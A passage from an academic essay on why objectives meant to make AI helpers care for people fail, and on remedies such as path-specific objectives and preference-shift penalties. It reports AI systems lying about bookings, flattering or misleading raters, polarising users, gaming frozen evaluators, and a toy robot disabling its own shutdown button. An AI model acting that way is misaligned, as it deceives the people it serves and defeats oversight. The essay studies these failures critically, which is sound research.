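Nobody in the cleaning example has beliefs or habits for the robot to change. The general results therefore apply to care proxies without a special theory of care, and they can even explain flattery. The robot's objective omits the accuracy of the woman's beliefs about her balance, and flattering her raises the robot's score while making those beliefs less accurate.

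However, all these theorems compare a proxy with a fixed true objective. When a recommender turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, it changes the standard by which he judges the result. We can't use the theorems to tell whether the recommender has failed him until someone chooses between his old standard and his new one. The common-cause view doesn't settle that choice either, but it does identify the change in Bob as what needs to be judged.

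Control over the person also explains why some general remedies may not work for care. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep benefiting from an incomplete objective if she regularly updates it to include what currently matters most, and if the robot acts slowly and efficiently between updates. They note that the robot must not interfere with her ability to make these updates. Neth considers the less demanding remedy of stopping optimisation when things get worse. Either remedy could work if the robot's boxes were blocking the neighbour's door, because the woman could see the problem. But if the robot had persuaded her that she no longer needed her walking frame, she might not see anything to correct.

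The common-cause view may also help predict what form a new failure will take. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations in which their chatbot lied about bookings, it learned to talk users out of booking. The general results suggest that fixing one failure may lead to another, and the common-cause view predicts that the new one will probably also involve influencing the user. The example is weak support for this view, though, because a chatbot that can only talk has few other ways to raise its score.

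### Sorting the failures

The table below lists failures from all the objectives, including approval and clicks. A failure goes under the proxy-specific view if a different objective, or a different function of the same measurements, would avoid it. Failures that occur with several proxies, or that come from an accidental correlation or a rough estimate, go under the general-proxy view. Some failures could also go under another view. For example, the broad common-cause view covers a helper that lowers another agent's payoff, but this failure is listed under the proxy-specific view because a different function of the same payoffs removes it.

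Six of the fifteen failures require shaping the helped agent's goals or behaviour. Experiments have produced only two of those six, compared with seven of the other nine. Neither of the two was produced with any of the four care proxies.

| Failure | Objective | Needs shaping? | Evidence | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot hovers instead of landing | Empowerment | No | Experiment | Proxy-specific |
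| Useless switches replace real goals | Empowerment | No | Proof | Proxy-specific |
| Rough estimate leads helper to block the goal | Empowerment | No | Experiment | General-proxy |
| Person wanders at random | Effective empowerment | Yes | Calculation | Common-cause |
| People hold false beliefs about each other | Human power | Yes | Hypothesis | Common-cause |
| Bystander loses power | Empowerment, inferred goals | No | Experiment | General-proxy |
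| Helper infers the wrong goal | Inferred goals | No | Experiment | Proxy-specific |
| Helper avoids learning the real goal | Inferred goals | No | Experiment | Common-cause, broad reading only |
| Helper changes the person's goal | Inferred goals | Yes | Proof | Common-cause |
| Helper lowers the other agent's payoff | Inequity aversion | No | Experiment | Proxy-specific |
| Helper destroys its own surplus | Inequity aversion | No | Calculation | Proxy-specific |
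| False storm warning keeps the person at home | Influence | Yes | Thought experiment | Common-cause |
| Recommender polarises its users | Clicks | Yes | Experiment | Common-cause |
| Chatbot lies about a booking | Approval | Yes | Experiment | Common-cause |
| Chatbot keeps saying goodbye | Approval | No | Experiment | General-proxy |

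## Does removing the incentive to change the person remove the failure?

In six of the fifteen failures collected so far, the helper gains by changing someone. If the removal claim is right, those six should disappear once the helper gains nothing by changing people. Researchers have proposed several methods for removing that gain, and these methods reduce the unwanted influence in simulations. But a person may still change as a side effect of what the helper does, and the helper is often no longer rewarded for changes the person would welcome.

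### Scoring with a model of the uninfluenced person

Everitt and colleagues suggest a remedy for their recommender, which earns reward for clicks and can get more of them by changing users' opinions. The designers first train a separate model of a user's preferences, then reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, whatever the real user does. Making the real user angrier or more predictable earns no extra reward, because the model stays the same. In the diagram, no path runs from the decision through the user's opinions to the reward. The recommender still earns more reward by raising predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts the user would like.

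For this to work, the model must predict what the original user would click. Weeks of recommendations may change the user, and a model trained on the changed user's clicks would build that change into the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

Chatbots show why this condition matters. Their developers also reward them with a separately trained model of people's preferences, but raters judge an answer after reading it. They rate it higher if it has charmed or misled them, and the preference model learns to predict that higher rating. Carroll and colleagues, in their work on influenceable reward functions, compare this kind of training to rewarding a person's final judgment. They suggest it may teach a chatbot to win raters over by flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. Freezing the preference model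 doesn't help if the answers had already influenced the raters it learned from.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea to helpers that make many decisions in a row. They turn the hypothetical used to test for a control incentive into the training objective. The designer chooses a default action $\bar a$, and the agent looks for the action $a$ that maximises

$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

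This is the total reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate state $Z$ develops as it would have after the default action. The agent gets credit for everything except what it achieves by changing $Z$.

Designers must estimate how $Z$ would have developed. The most principled way is to simulate a default policy they trust. They can also use a rule for how the state usually changes, or hold it at its current value, as Everitt and colleagues' frozen model does. When effects unfold over more than one step, designers can't get this estimate from experiments alone. They need a simulator or further assumptions, because nobody can observe how the old woman's week would have gone if the robot had acted differently but her beliefs had developed as though it hadn't.

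In a small test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is in the way, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates the value of the short path as though the person were still standing there, gets zero, and takes the long path.

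But if the person falls into the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a strength in many cases, since the agent adapts to changes it didn't seek. It is less reassuring in an objective meant to stand in for care, because an agent that gains nothing by changing the person's position has no reason to pull the person out.

Their second test used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. It caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it showed each user the same topics more often.

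Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method provides safety only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions, but they know of no way to prove this. They also describe a case where the method would fail, in which the content that most interests a user also happens to radicalise them. The simulation measured how far preferences moved, and the researchers say they don't know what desirable movement would look like. The results therefore show that removing the incentive reduces change, but not how much harm this prevents.

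Something similar could happen in the old woman's house. Suppose the robot scores each act as if she were exactly as she would be under Wait. It then fetches her glasses, because Teach and Flatter score 0. It gains nothing if she grows weaker, but she may grow weaker anyway because she no longer gets up for her glasses. When there is nothing to fetch, Teach, Flatter and Wait all score 0, so the objective gives the robot no reason to avoid flattery.

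### Penalising changes in preferences

A designer can also leave the incentive in place and try to outweigh it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, reward a recommender for

$$\hat r(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}}),$$

where $\hat r(u)$ is how much the chosen items would engage a user with preferences $u$. The first term uses the user's actual preferences at step $t$, and the second uses the preferences the user started with. The third uses the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random, which the researchers treat as an approximation to having no recommender. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two terms matter. A recommender that greatly changes its users may do well on the first term, but it will probably do badly on the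 others.

They tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and so engaged more, if they came to hold certain preferences. Some recommenders planned one step ahead and others planned over the whole session. With the penalty included, the three terms of the objective had equal weight.

| Training | Engagement, actual preferences | Engagement, initial preferences | Engagement, preferences under random choice |
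|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole session | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Whole session, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead drove users' preferences towards a single point, and its choices were worthless when judged by users' original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced the recommender's engagement by about 30%. The gains in the last two columns are partly to be expected, because the penalised recommenders were trained on exactly those quantities. But the plots also show that users' preferences stayed closer to where they would have been without the recommender's influence.

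In practice, a company couldn't read its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. For recommenders trained entirely on this model, the penalty still raised the sum of the three scores substantially, from 3.36 to 15.52. However, the model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's sum as 7.17, which made it look safer than it was. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it could have misled a company that used it to decide whether a system was safe enough to release.

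The penalty would not make the robot teach the old woman. Suppose the robot's reward is her actual score plus $w$ times the score she would have given if she had stayed as she was. Fetch earns $2 + 2w$, Teach earns 3 and Flatter earns 4. The robot flatters if $w$ is below 1 and fetches if it is above 1, but no value of $w$ makes it teach. Since flattery earns 4 and waiting earns nothing, the robot goes back to flattering her whenever there is nothing to fetch.

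### Short horizons

Bob's recommender gained by turning him into a conspiracy theorist only if it planned at least three steps ahead, which suggests giving helpers shorter planning horizons. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and makes influence less worthwhile if the benefits come late. But they also find that it keeps the helper from accounting for the long-term costs of influence, and YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

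No single planning horizon prevents every kind of influence. In one constructed example, influencing the person is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another, it is best for every odd horizon and no even one. A simulated recommender that looked one step ahead pushed users in the same direction as one that planned over the whole session, though less far.

A system can also plan further ahead than its designers think. Suppose a video site always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole visit. Each choice looks like a single step, but the prediction includes what the viewer will watch later, which depends on what the site recommends later. If the company keeps retraining the predictor on new data and the predictions are accurate enough, the site will end up with the policy that long-term planning would produce.

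A short horizon also discourages slow kinds of help. The old woman might need weeks of practice to learn to get up after a fall, whereas a compliment pleases her at once. If the robot counted only today's score, it would have even less reason to teach her.

Sebastian Farquhar and others proposed myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval in 2025 to keep the safety of a short horizon without this drawback. The helper optimises one step at a time, but an overseer rewards each step according to where it is likely to lead. A physiotherapist could then approve of the first lesson on the day it happened. The robot would gain nothing from a long plan to change what the woman or the physiotherapist later approved of. It could still gain by misleading the physiotherapist that day, so the method depends on an overseer who can judge the woman's benefit independently of the robot.

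### Eight answers to whose judgment counts

These remedies depend on a choice about whose judgment of the helper should count when a person can change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and work out the best policy under each in five examples: Bob; Diana, who is tired; Derek, who wants to be a poet; a reader who loses trust in a site after seeing clickbait; and Charlie, who drinks less water than he wants to.

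| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Influence it can still reward | Does it collapse into doing nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converting Bob, given at least three steps | No |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Converting Bob, even with one step | No |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Pushing Derek into poetry | No |
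| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Pushing Derek into poetry, serving clickbait | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, if they develop as they would have without the system | None | In all five examples |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step only | Pushing Derek into poetry, serving clickbait | No |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice, but can include changing the person away from it | No |
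| ParetoUD | Those of every version of the person the system could bring about | Only what every version rates at least as highly as doing nothing | In four of the five |

Even an assistant that optimizes initial reward may serve someone's original preferences best by changing them, as with Derek. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, because he always falls one unit short of his target, whatever it is. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and he then drinks two. By his original standard, this raises his rating from −1 to a perfect 0. But he is now anxious and still missing his target, and by his new standard he rates the same two units at −5.

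Judging a helper by the person's initial preferences can also reward it for keeping her from changing. Suppose a player who cares only about plates is in the version of *Overcooked* where players come to enjoy whichever job they do. Delivering a single onion would make her start to enjoy that job, and she would then deliver fewer plates. A robot that serves her initial preferences therefore blocks her from putting an onion in the pot, even when the onion would improve the team's score. Retraining the robot on her latest preferences may not help, because the robot has kept them from changing.

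Path-specific objectives avoid Charlie's problem because they hold his target fixed both when predicting his behaviour and when judging it. If his target had stayed at two, he would have gone on drinking one, so frightening him earns no reward. In the old woman's case, the same rule removes the reward for teaching her. A robot that held only her standards fixed could earn credit for teaching, since she already wants to be able to get up after a fall. But it could also earn credit for frightening her about falls until she practised all day.

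### Influence that nobody would object to

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence without having to decide which version of a person is right. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad\text{for every } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the total rating expected from the version of the person with cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another.

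Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whichever career Taylor takes up, Taylor would then prefer to have chosen it, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The assistant is therefore allowed to encourage Taylor towards either career. Every policy that influences Bob fails, because the original Bob would rather be left alone. Diana's trainer isn't allowed to nudge her off the couch either, because the tired Diana objects.

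The condition covers every version of the person that the system could bring about, including versions that only manipulation would produce. Suppose enough flattery would make the old woman so sure of her balance that she considered lessons in getting up a waste of time. The flattered woman would rate Teach below Wait, so the robot may not teach, even if it never flatters her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be too restrictive, but add that if a system can do nothing that every version would accept, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it.

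### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They argue that machines people use every day will shape what those people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. In a paper for a workshop in January 2026, they propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being within five limits:

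- Inner coherence limits how far the system sets her immediate wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much she would object to what happened, judging by her preferences at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast her preferences move away from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences do not grow on average.
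- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to protect her options more when it is less sure what she wants.

Epistemic integrity separates Teach from Flatter better than the other limits do. Telling the woman that she is too steady to need her frame makes her beliefs less accurate, while showing her how to get up doesn't. To apply this limit, somebody has to measure the error in her beliefs, which a physiotherapist could do with a balance test. But the limit would allow the robot to hide her pen until she gave up crosswords, as long as the robot told her nothing false.

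Reflective endorsement is weaker on its own, because it relies on her final judgment, and a helper may have shaped that. Bounded influence has a precise form:

$$\sum_t d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B,$$

with a separate cap on the change at any one step. Here $d$ is a distance between expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and $B$ is the total change allowed. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary, so that a teaching program might be compared with a human tutor. The distance measures the size of a change and says nothing about whether it is good. Because it compares averages, a recommender that pushed half its users to the left and half to the right could also pass, if the designer applied the formula to all users together.

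Kanwal and Tran ran no experiments. They leave open how to represent preferences, which distance to use and where to set the limits, and describe these as partly moral choices. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

### The remedies and the other care proxies

Farquhar and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues ran their experiments on recommenders and one hungry agent by a river. They did not test empowerment, inequity aversion or influence rewards, but the formulas suggest what the same remedies would do for those objectives.

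Capacity, the maximum form of empowerment, does not depend on a person's wishes or habits, so using it in effect already removes the incentive to change the person. Du and colleagues' copilot still hovered, which is direct evidence against the narrow reading of the claim that removing this incentive removes the failure. Removing it doesn't protect bystanders either, so researchers tried counting a bystander's empowerment as well.

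Removing the incentive helps effective empowerment more. If a designer calculated it from how the old woman would have behaved without the robot, the robot would gain nothing by making her pick doors at random. But it would still get no credit for freeing a stuck door that she no longer tried. For Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power, the designer could hold people's reasoning and beliefs at a baseline. The robot would then have no reason to deceive them, but it would also have no reason to let the woman rest before a decision.

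Under inequity aversion, the remedy can make matters worse. Suppose the designer fixes the woman's payoff in the robot's objective at what it would have been without the robot. The robot then no longer gains by turning down her heating when she is ahead. But in the earlier example, the robot has 10, she has 4 and its guilt weight is 1.5. Helping her at no cost to itself now leaves its utility at 1, while destroying six of its own units still raises it to 4. Giving her those six units would also raise it to 4, so the robot has no reason to prefer that to destroying them.

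The designer could instead hold only her idea of comfort constant and let the temperature vary. The robot would then gain nothing by persuading her that a cold room is pleasant, but an envious robot would still turn the heating down.

If the designer holds the woman's behaviour fixed, an influence reward is always zero. If the designer holds only her goals fixed, the robot could be rewarded for a reminder that got her out for a walk, but not for talking her out of wanting walks. It could still be rewarded for a false storm warning, which changes her beliefs but not her goals. Holding her beliefs fixed as well would remove the reward for the warning, but also for the reminder, which works by changing what she believes, such as what time she thinks it is.

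## When is influencing someone part of caring for them?

A robot that gains nothing by changing the old woman has no reason to teach her how to get up after a fall. Human carers change people constantly, often on purpose. The developmental psychologist Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, notes that teachers and therapists have to balance guidance against autonomy while helping people form their own goals. Parents pass on their values to children who may later reject those values. Control over a person therefore can't be the fault in itself, and the common-cause view needs some way to distinguish a good teacher's influence from a flatterer's.

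### The fox and the grapes

People worried that a helper could satisfy someone by getting them to want less long before there were household robots. In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) calls a want that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference. He thinks the adjustment happens unconsciously, in reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*.

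Elster uses the fable against utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if he is kept away from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is sure he won't get any, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton separates two complaints about judging policies by whether they satisfy people's wants. The first is that if wants can adapt without limit, every policy will satisfy them, so the theory gives no guidance. The second is that it seems wrong to call satisfying an adapted want good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes. Both complaints apply to a robot rewarded for the woman's satisfaction. If it can adjust what she wants, it can make almost any arrangement of her house score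 well.

The economist Amartya Sen criticised utility as a measure of well-being partly because women often adapt their preferences to their circumstances. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She describes Vasanti, who stayed in an abusive marriage for years and seems to have found the abuse painful and bad but also part of a woman's lot. Vasanti eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

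One could object that Vasanti never preferred the abuse and only put up with it because she saw no alternative. In that case, only her behaviour had adapted. A robot using inverse planning would still have inferred her preferences wrongly, because it would have taken her staying as evidence that she wanted to stay.

The fox's opinion of the grapes can change without anyone manipulating him. Satisfaction can therefore mislead a helper that has done nothing to influence it, which supports the general-proxy view. On the common-cause view, a helper rewarded for satisfaction also has a reason to cause such changes.

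Wanting less isn't always a loss, either. Holton contrasts the fox with a Stoic or a Buddhist who deliberately adjusts their desires to fit the world, which he thinks can be perfectly rational. The old woman might decide to stop minding that she can no longer dig her garden. One difference from the fox is that she would know what she was doing. That would count against a robot that tried to change her desires without telling her, but it would not settle the case of someone who knowingly asks for flattery.

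### Her good and the signs of it

*Welfare and Rational Care* (Darwall, 2002) argues that the object of care is a person and not merely a state of affairs. Someone who cares for an old woman wants things to go well for her, for her sake. In principle, a person could want things to go well for her on a whim, without caring about her, much as some people come to want money for itself. If things then went badly for her, he would be frustrated, whereas someone who cared would be sad on her behalf.

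Darwall defines a person's welfare as what one should want for her insofar as one cares about her. This can differ from what she herself values. A depressed man may agree that an evening with friends would be better for him and still ask why that matters. People also give up some of their own welfare for things they value more, which would make no sense if their welfare were simply whatever they valued. A robot that inferred the woman's goals perfectly and never influenced them could therefore still neglect her good, because of a fault in the proxy that has nothing to do with control.

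Another of Darwall's examples is a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people could agree on all the other facts and still disagree about whether the belief is good for him. Darwall concludes that welfare is a normative concept, meaning that a claim about someone's welfare is a claim about what one ought to want. If he is right, no sensor can detect whether a false compliment benefits the old woman, even if it never leads to a fall. This would also explain why Carroll and colleagues could use the same mathematics to describe either good or bad influence.

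Darwall's account does separate teaching from flattery, because someone who cared about the woman would want her to be able to get up and wouldn't want her misled about her balance. But Darwall defines welfare in terms of care, so an engineer can't use his account to define welfare first and then build a machine that cares by pursuing it. He answers the charge of circularity by saying that care needs no definition, because sympathetic concern is a natural psychological state that we can recognise and refer to. That answer may satisfy a philosopher, but it doesn't give the engineer anything to compute.

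Spivak describes care as seeing a possibility for something, such as a happy life for a child, and staying faithful to that possibility beyond any particular measure or goal. The carer tries to learn how the child is actually doing and uses that to recognize when a measure has stopped working.

He also suggests what a caring machine would need. If an AI looked after its own servers, their decline would have to bother it, and repairing them should be the easiest way to make that stop. Other ways could exist, as long as they were harder. A household robot that was able to flatter the woman would therefore still pass if helping her were the easier way to do well. In the invented example with the glasses, the robot fails because flattery scores higher than teaching. Spivak says he doesn't know how to specify the condition for a real machine.

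A thought experiment from AI alignment research draws a related distinction between goals a machine might have. A mother could have a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. The second child has a reason to look for things she would mistake for hard work. He can do this without changing her or even meeting her, by imagining what would fool her.

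This is a problem for the removal claim. A robot scored by a frozen model of the uninfluenced woman can still raise its score by finding acts that the model rates too highly, such as arranging a room very neatly but in a way that stops her crossing it with her walking frame. On this argument, aiming at anyone's evaluation encourages the failure, even if the evaluator can't change.

The reward used in training may also differ from what the trained machine pursues. A chatbot trained on approval might come to seek it, or might pick up habits that happened to earn approval. An incentive in the objective is therefore weaker evidence about the machine's aims than proponents of the common-cause view tend to assume.

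A critic can object that any machine that plans must evaluate its plans somehow, so every planner resembles the second child. The usual reply is that the first child can be wrong about what counts as hard work but isn't searching for ways to be wrong. Accounts of how a mind like the first child's would work are speculative, and nobody knows yet whether engineers can build one that plans very capably.

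### A response that the carer must not demand

In *Caring*, Noddings (1984) treats the other person's response as part of caring. Two people are in a caring relation if and only if one cares for the other and the other recognises that she does. The carer gives the other person her full attention and lets his needs and projects move her to act. He doesn't have to thank her. A child may complete the relation simply by growing and following his own interests where she can see it.

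This makes the old woman's reaction important in a way it isn't in Darwall's account. A robot that met all her needs but left her feeling handled would be missing something, even if her pulse and diet looked good. In *Caring in education* (2005), Noddings criticises researchers who measure how caring teachers are by scoring their observable behaviour, because a high scorer's students may not feel cared for.

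Noddings's account also makes the cared-for person's response an obvious target for training. Training on thumbs-up ratings rewards a chatbot for getting something like that person's recognition of care, whether or not anything like care is present. Noddings says a carer may gladly accept a response, but that demanding one is futile and inconsistent with caring. Rewarding a machine for getting the response is arguably a way of demanding it, and to that extent her account supports the common-cause view.

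A person's response can also fail to show what they think or want when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Noddings borrows an example from the teacher John Holt, who watched a maths lesson with coloured rods. The teacher asked what fraction the blue rod, 9 units long, was of the black rod, 7 units long. A capable girl called Barbara said seven-ninths. When the teacher hesitated, she stared at him instead of the rods and said nine-sevenths. Her second answer was right, but Holt saw no sign that she knew why. Likewise, the old woman might ask for tea because the robot has already filled the kettle, and the robot would learn little from her request about what she wanted.

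Noddings also describes people who respond as if someone cared for them when nobody does. Some have enough strength from earlier relationships to assume the best. Some are self-centred and expect attention. Others have begun to look after the person who was supposed to look after them. The old woman would be doing this if she praised the robot to spare the feelings of the daughter who bought it. A warm response is therefore weak evidence of care, even when the helper has never tried to influence the person who gives it.

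Noddings allows a carer to try to lead someone to better values, as long as the carer starts from what that person actually feels and wants. Her example of failure is Thomas Gradgrind, the schoolmaster in Dickens's *Hard Times*, who loves his daughter Louisa but forbids her to wonder about anything. She grows up out of touch with her own feelings. Gradgrind fails because he has decided what Louisa should become and pays no attention to her response. He isn't trying to win her approval.

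If Noddings is right, rewarding control over a person's response explains only some failures of care. Removing the woman's response from the robot's reward would stop it from courting her but could make it more like Gradgrind.

### What she can do alone afterwards

Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Computational Principles of Caregiving*, a one-paragraph conference abstract, offers an account closer to something a machine could use. Caring actions maximise the other person's utility at a later time, when she has to act by herself. The abstract contains no formula, but one way to write the idea is

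$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V_h(s_T)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the carer's policy and $T$ is the moment when the carer steps back. The situation $s_T$ includes the person's skills as well as her surroundings, and $V_h$ is how well she can then do without help. Kleiman-Weiner says that a carer can't optimise this quantity directly. Care works instead by shaping the environment, reducing risks and letting someone explore safely.

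Suppose the robot is due to leave for a month. Fetching the woman's glasses today won't help her while it is away, and flattering her may lead her to walk without her frame. Teaching her to get up will help. Under this objective, the robot therefore chooses Teach, which it did not do under path-specific training or the penalty on changed preferences. It chooses Teach because the objective rewards it for changing her, so if this is a fair account of care, a strong instrumental control incentive can be part of caring.

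The difficulty is that someone has to decide what counts as doing well. If the woman decides at time $T$, the robot could spend its last weeks persuading her that all she needs is a chair by the window. She would then judge that she manages very well alone, but only because she had stopped wanting what she could not get.

The account also fits some kinds of care badly. Kleiman-Weiner says that with elderly people the emphasis moves from increasing capacity to preserving it. But a nurse who sits with a dying man isn't preserving his capacity for a time when he will have to cope alone, and nearly everyone would agree that she is caring for him.

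Gopnik's account of parents suggests a way to limit the chair-by-the-window problem. Good caregivers raise people who can revise or reject the values they were given. One could ask whether the woman could undo what the robot had done to her once it had gone and she had the relevant facts. She could at any time stop practising how to get up. She would probably stop believing the flattery after a physiotherapist's balance test, so the robot would have a reason to keep her away from one.

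Spivak makes a similar point about how care ends. Parents hand over a child's care to the child, but only when they see the child taking it on. A system rewarded for approval in every conversation gets no reward from a user who no longer needs it, so its objective discourages it from handing over care even if it never misleads anyone.

### The kindly master

Republican political philosophers, whose tradition goes back to ancient Rome, object to some kinds of power over people even when the powerful use it well. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (usually by attaching a cost), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person is dominated in a choice if someone else can interfere in it more or less at will. Pettit imagines an employer who could fire a worker for speaking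 out at election time but chooses not to. The worker speaks freely only because the employer permits it. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Pettit recalls the Roman image of a slave with a kind master, who is still unfree because he has a master.

Pettit's list of ways to interfere helps classify several of the robot's possible actions. A false storm warning misrepresents the option of going out, and flattery misrepresents the option of walking without the frame. Showing the woman how to get up gives her an option she didn't have. Hiding her pen until she gives up crosswords removes an option, so it counts as interference on Pettit's list, although Kanwal and Tran's limit on false beliefs allows it.

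Domination is harder to capture in a reward. IEET's *Freedom*, a technology-ethics institute's commentary on Pettit, says that someone is free in his sense if doors open when she pushes them and she doesn't need a doorkeeper's favour. If the robot could lock any of the four doors in the woman's hall but reliably left them open, Pettit would count it as a doorkeeper. Her empowerment would still be 2 bits, because it would be calculated with the robot's good behaviour as a fixed part of her surroundings.

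The same difference limits what removing an incentive can achieve. Domination requires only that the helper can interfere and knows that it can, even if it would gain nothing by interfering. A robot trained to gain nothing by deceiving the woman might never deceive her, but she would still depend on its continuing not to. On Pettit's view, the remedy is an outside check, such as a daughter who can inspect the robot's records or a switch that the woman controls. He asks for adequate rather than perfect security, meaning enough for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A robot that disabled its own destroy button, as in Heitzig and Potham's toy model, would remove such a check even if the woman benefited from keeping the robot.

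Pettit's account supports the broad reading of the common-cause view over the narrow one, because taking away someone's options can wrong her even if her goals and beliefs stay the same. The helper that froze a bystander took away the bystander's options, though neither reading covers that case.

It is uncertain whether a household robot can dominate anyone. Pettit has in mind agents who have a will of their own and are aware of their power. If the robot isn't such an agent, the company that controls it may be, since he allows that collective agents can interfere. Pettit also discusses a rival account by Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. Kolodny holds that both parties must be natural persons, which would rule out subordination to a robot.

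### The burning house

Buddhist writers use the term "near enemy" for a state that resembles a virtue but lacks its substance. In *The Path of Purification*, a fifth-century manual by the monk Buddhaghosa, the near enemy of compassion is worldly grief, and the near enemy of equanimity is indifference that comes from not understanding.

Sullberg's *Engineering Compassion* applies the idea to AI. He names pity, sentimentality and instrumental empathy as near enemies of compassion in people, and describes three counterparts in machines. A system may flatter people to achieve one fixed outcome, such as engagement, care only about a favoured group, or fail to notice who is suffering. Only the flattery involves a reward for influencing someone. The favoured group resembles the neglected bystander in the grid experiments, and failing to notice suffering is closer to inferring the wrong goal. The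 essay reports no tests, but if his list is right, it counts against the view that these failures share a single cause.

Sullberg describes equanimity as noticing another's stress and acting on it without making one's own stability depend on relieving it. This matters for Doctor and colleagues' definition of care as concern for stress relief. A robot that had to reduce the woman's distress to zero would have a reason to hush her when she cried for her dead husband, while an equanimous one could sit with her. Spivak wants almost the reverse, a machine that stays bothered by its charge's decline until it puts things right. Either design could go wrong. A bothered robot may silence the complaint, and an equanimous robot may be hard to distinguish from the outside from one that has stopped paying attention.

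Buddhism also holds that wanting less can be a real relief from suffering, which complicates the lesson of the fox. Elster opens his chapter with the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if it didn't rest on an illusion about the grapes. Kolm says that one should expose the illusion of desire. On this view, a helper may loosen someone's attachment to a thing by helping her see more clearly, but not by falsely telling her that it is worthless.

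The Lotus Sutra, a central scripture of Mahayana Buddhism, nevertheless defends a father who saves his children with a false promise. His house is on fire, and the children are too absorbed in their games to listen to his warnings. He tells them that the carts they have always wanted, drawn by goats, deer and oxen, are waiting outside the gate. They run out, and he gives each of them a much finer cart than he had promised. When the Buddha asks whether the father was guilty of falsehood, his disciple Shariputra says no, and that he would not have been guilty even if he had given them no cart, because he had meant from the start to get them out. The story illustrates skilful means, the practice of fitting a teaching to what its hearers can take in, and the sutra uses it to explain why the Buddha taught several paths when there was really only one.

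The father has an instrumental control incentive on his children's beliefs, since they would have stayed inside if they hadn't believed him. He also shapes the children in the full sense. If he was caring for them, then shaping someone, even by deception, isn't always a failure of care. The reply about bypasses works well here, because the false belief helps only by getting the children to safety.

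The traditions still disagree about the father. On Pettit's definition, he interferes with his children's choice by misrepresenting it, whatever his reasons. Gopnik's emphasis on autonomy is easier to reconcile with the story, since the children can see the fire for themselves once they are outside. It also counts in his favour that he tried the truth first, that he had no time to explain, and that the children were too young to grasp the danger. The old woman, however, can understand a warning about her balance, so a robot would need a much better excuse for lying to her for her own safety.

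The excuse would also be hard to check. The sutra's readers know that the fire is real and what the father intends, but the woman's family would have to work out whether the danger was real and what the robot intended. They couldn't rely on the robot's explanation, since the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained usually justified its harmful answers as good for the user.
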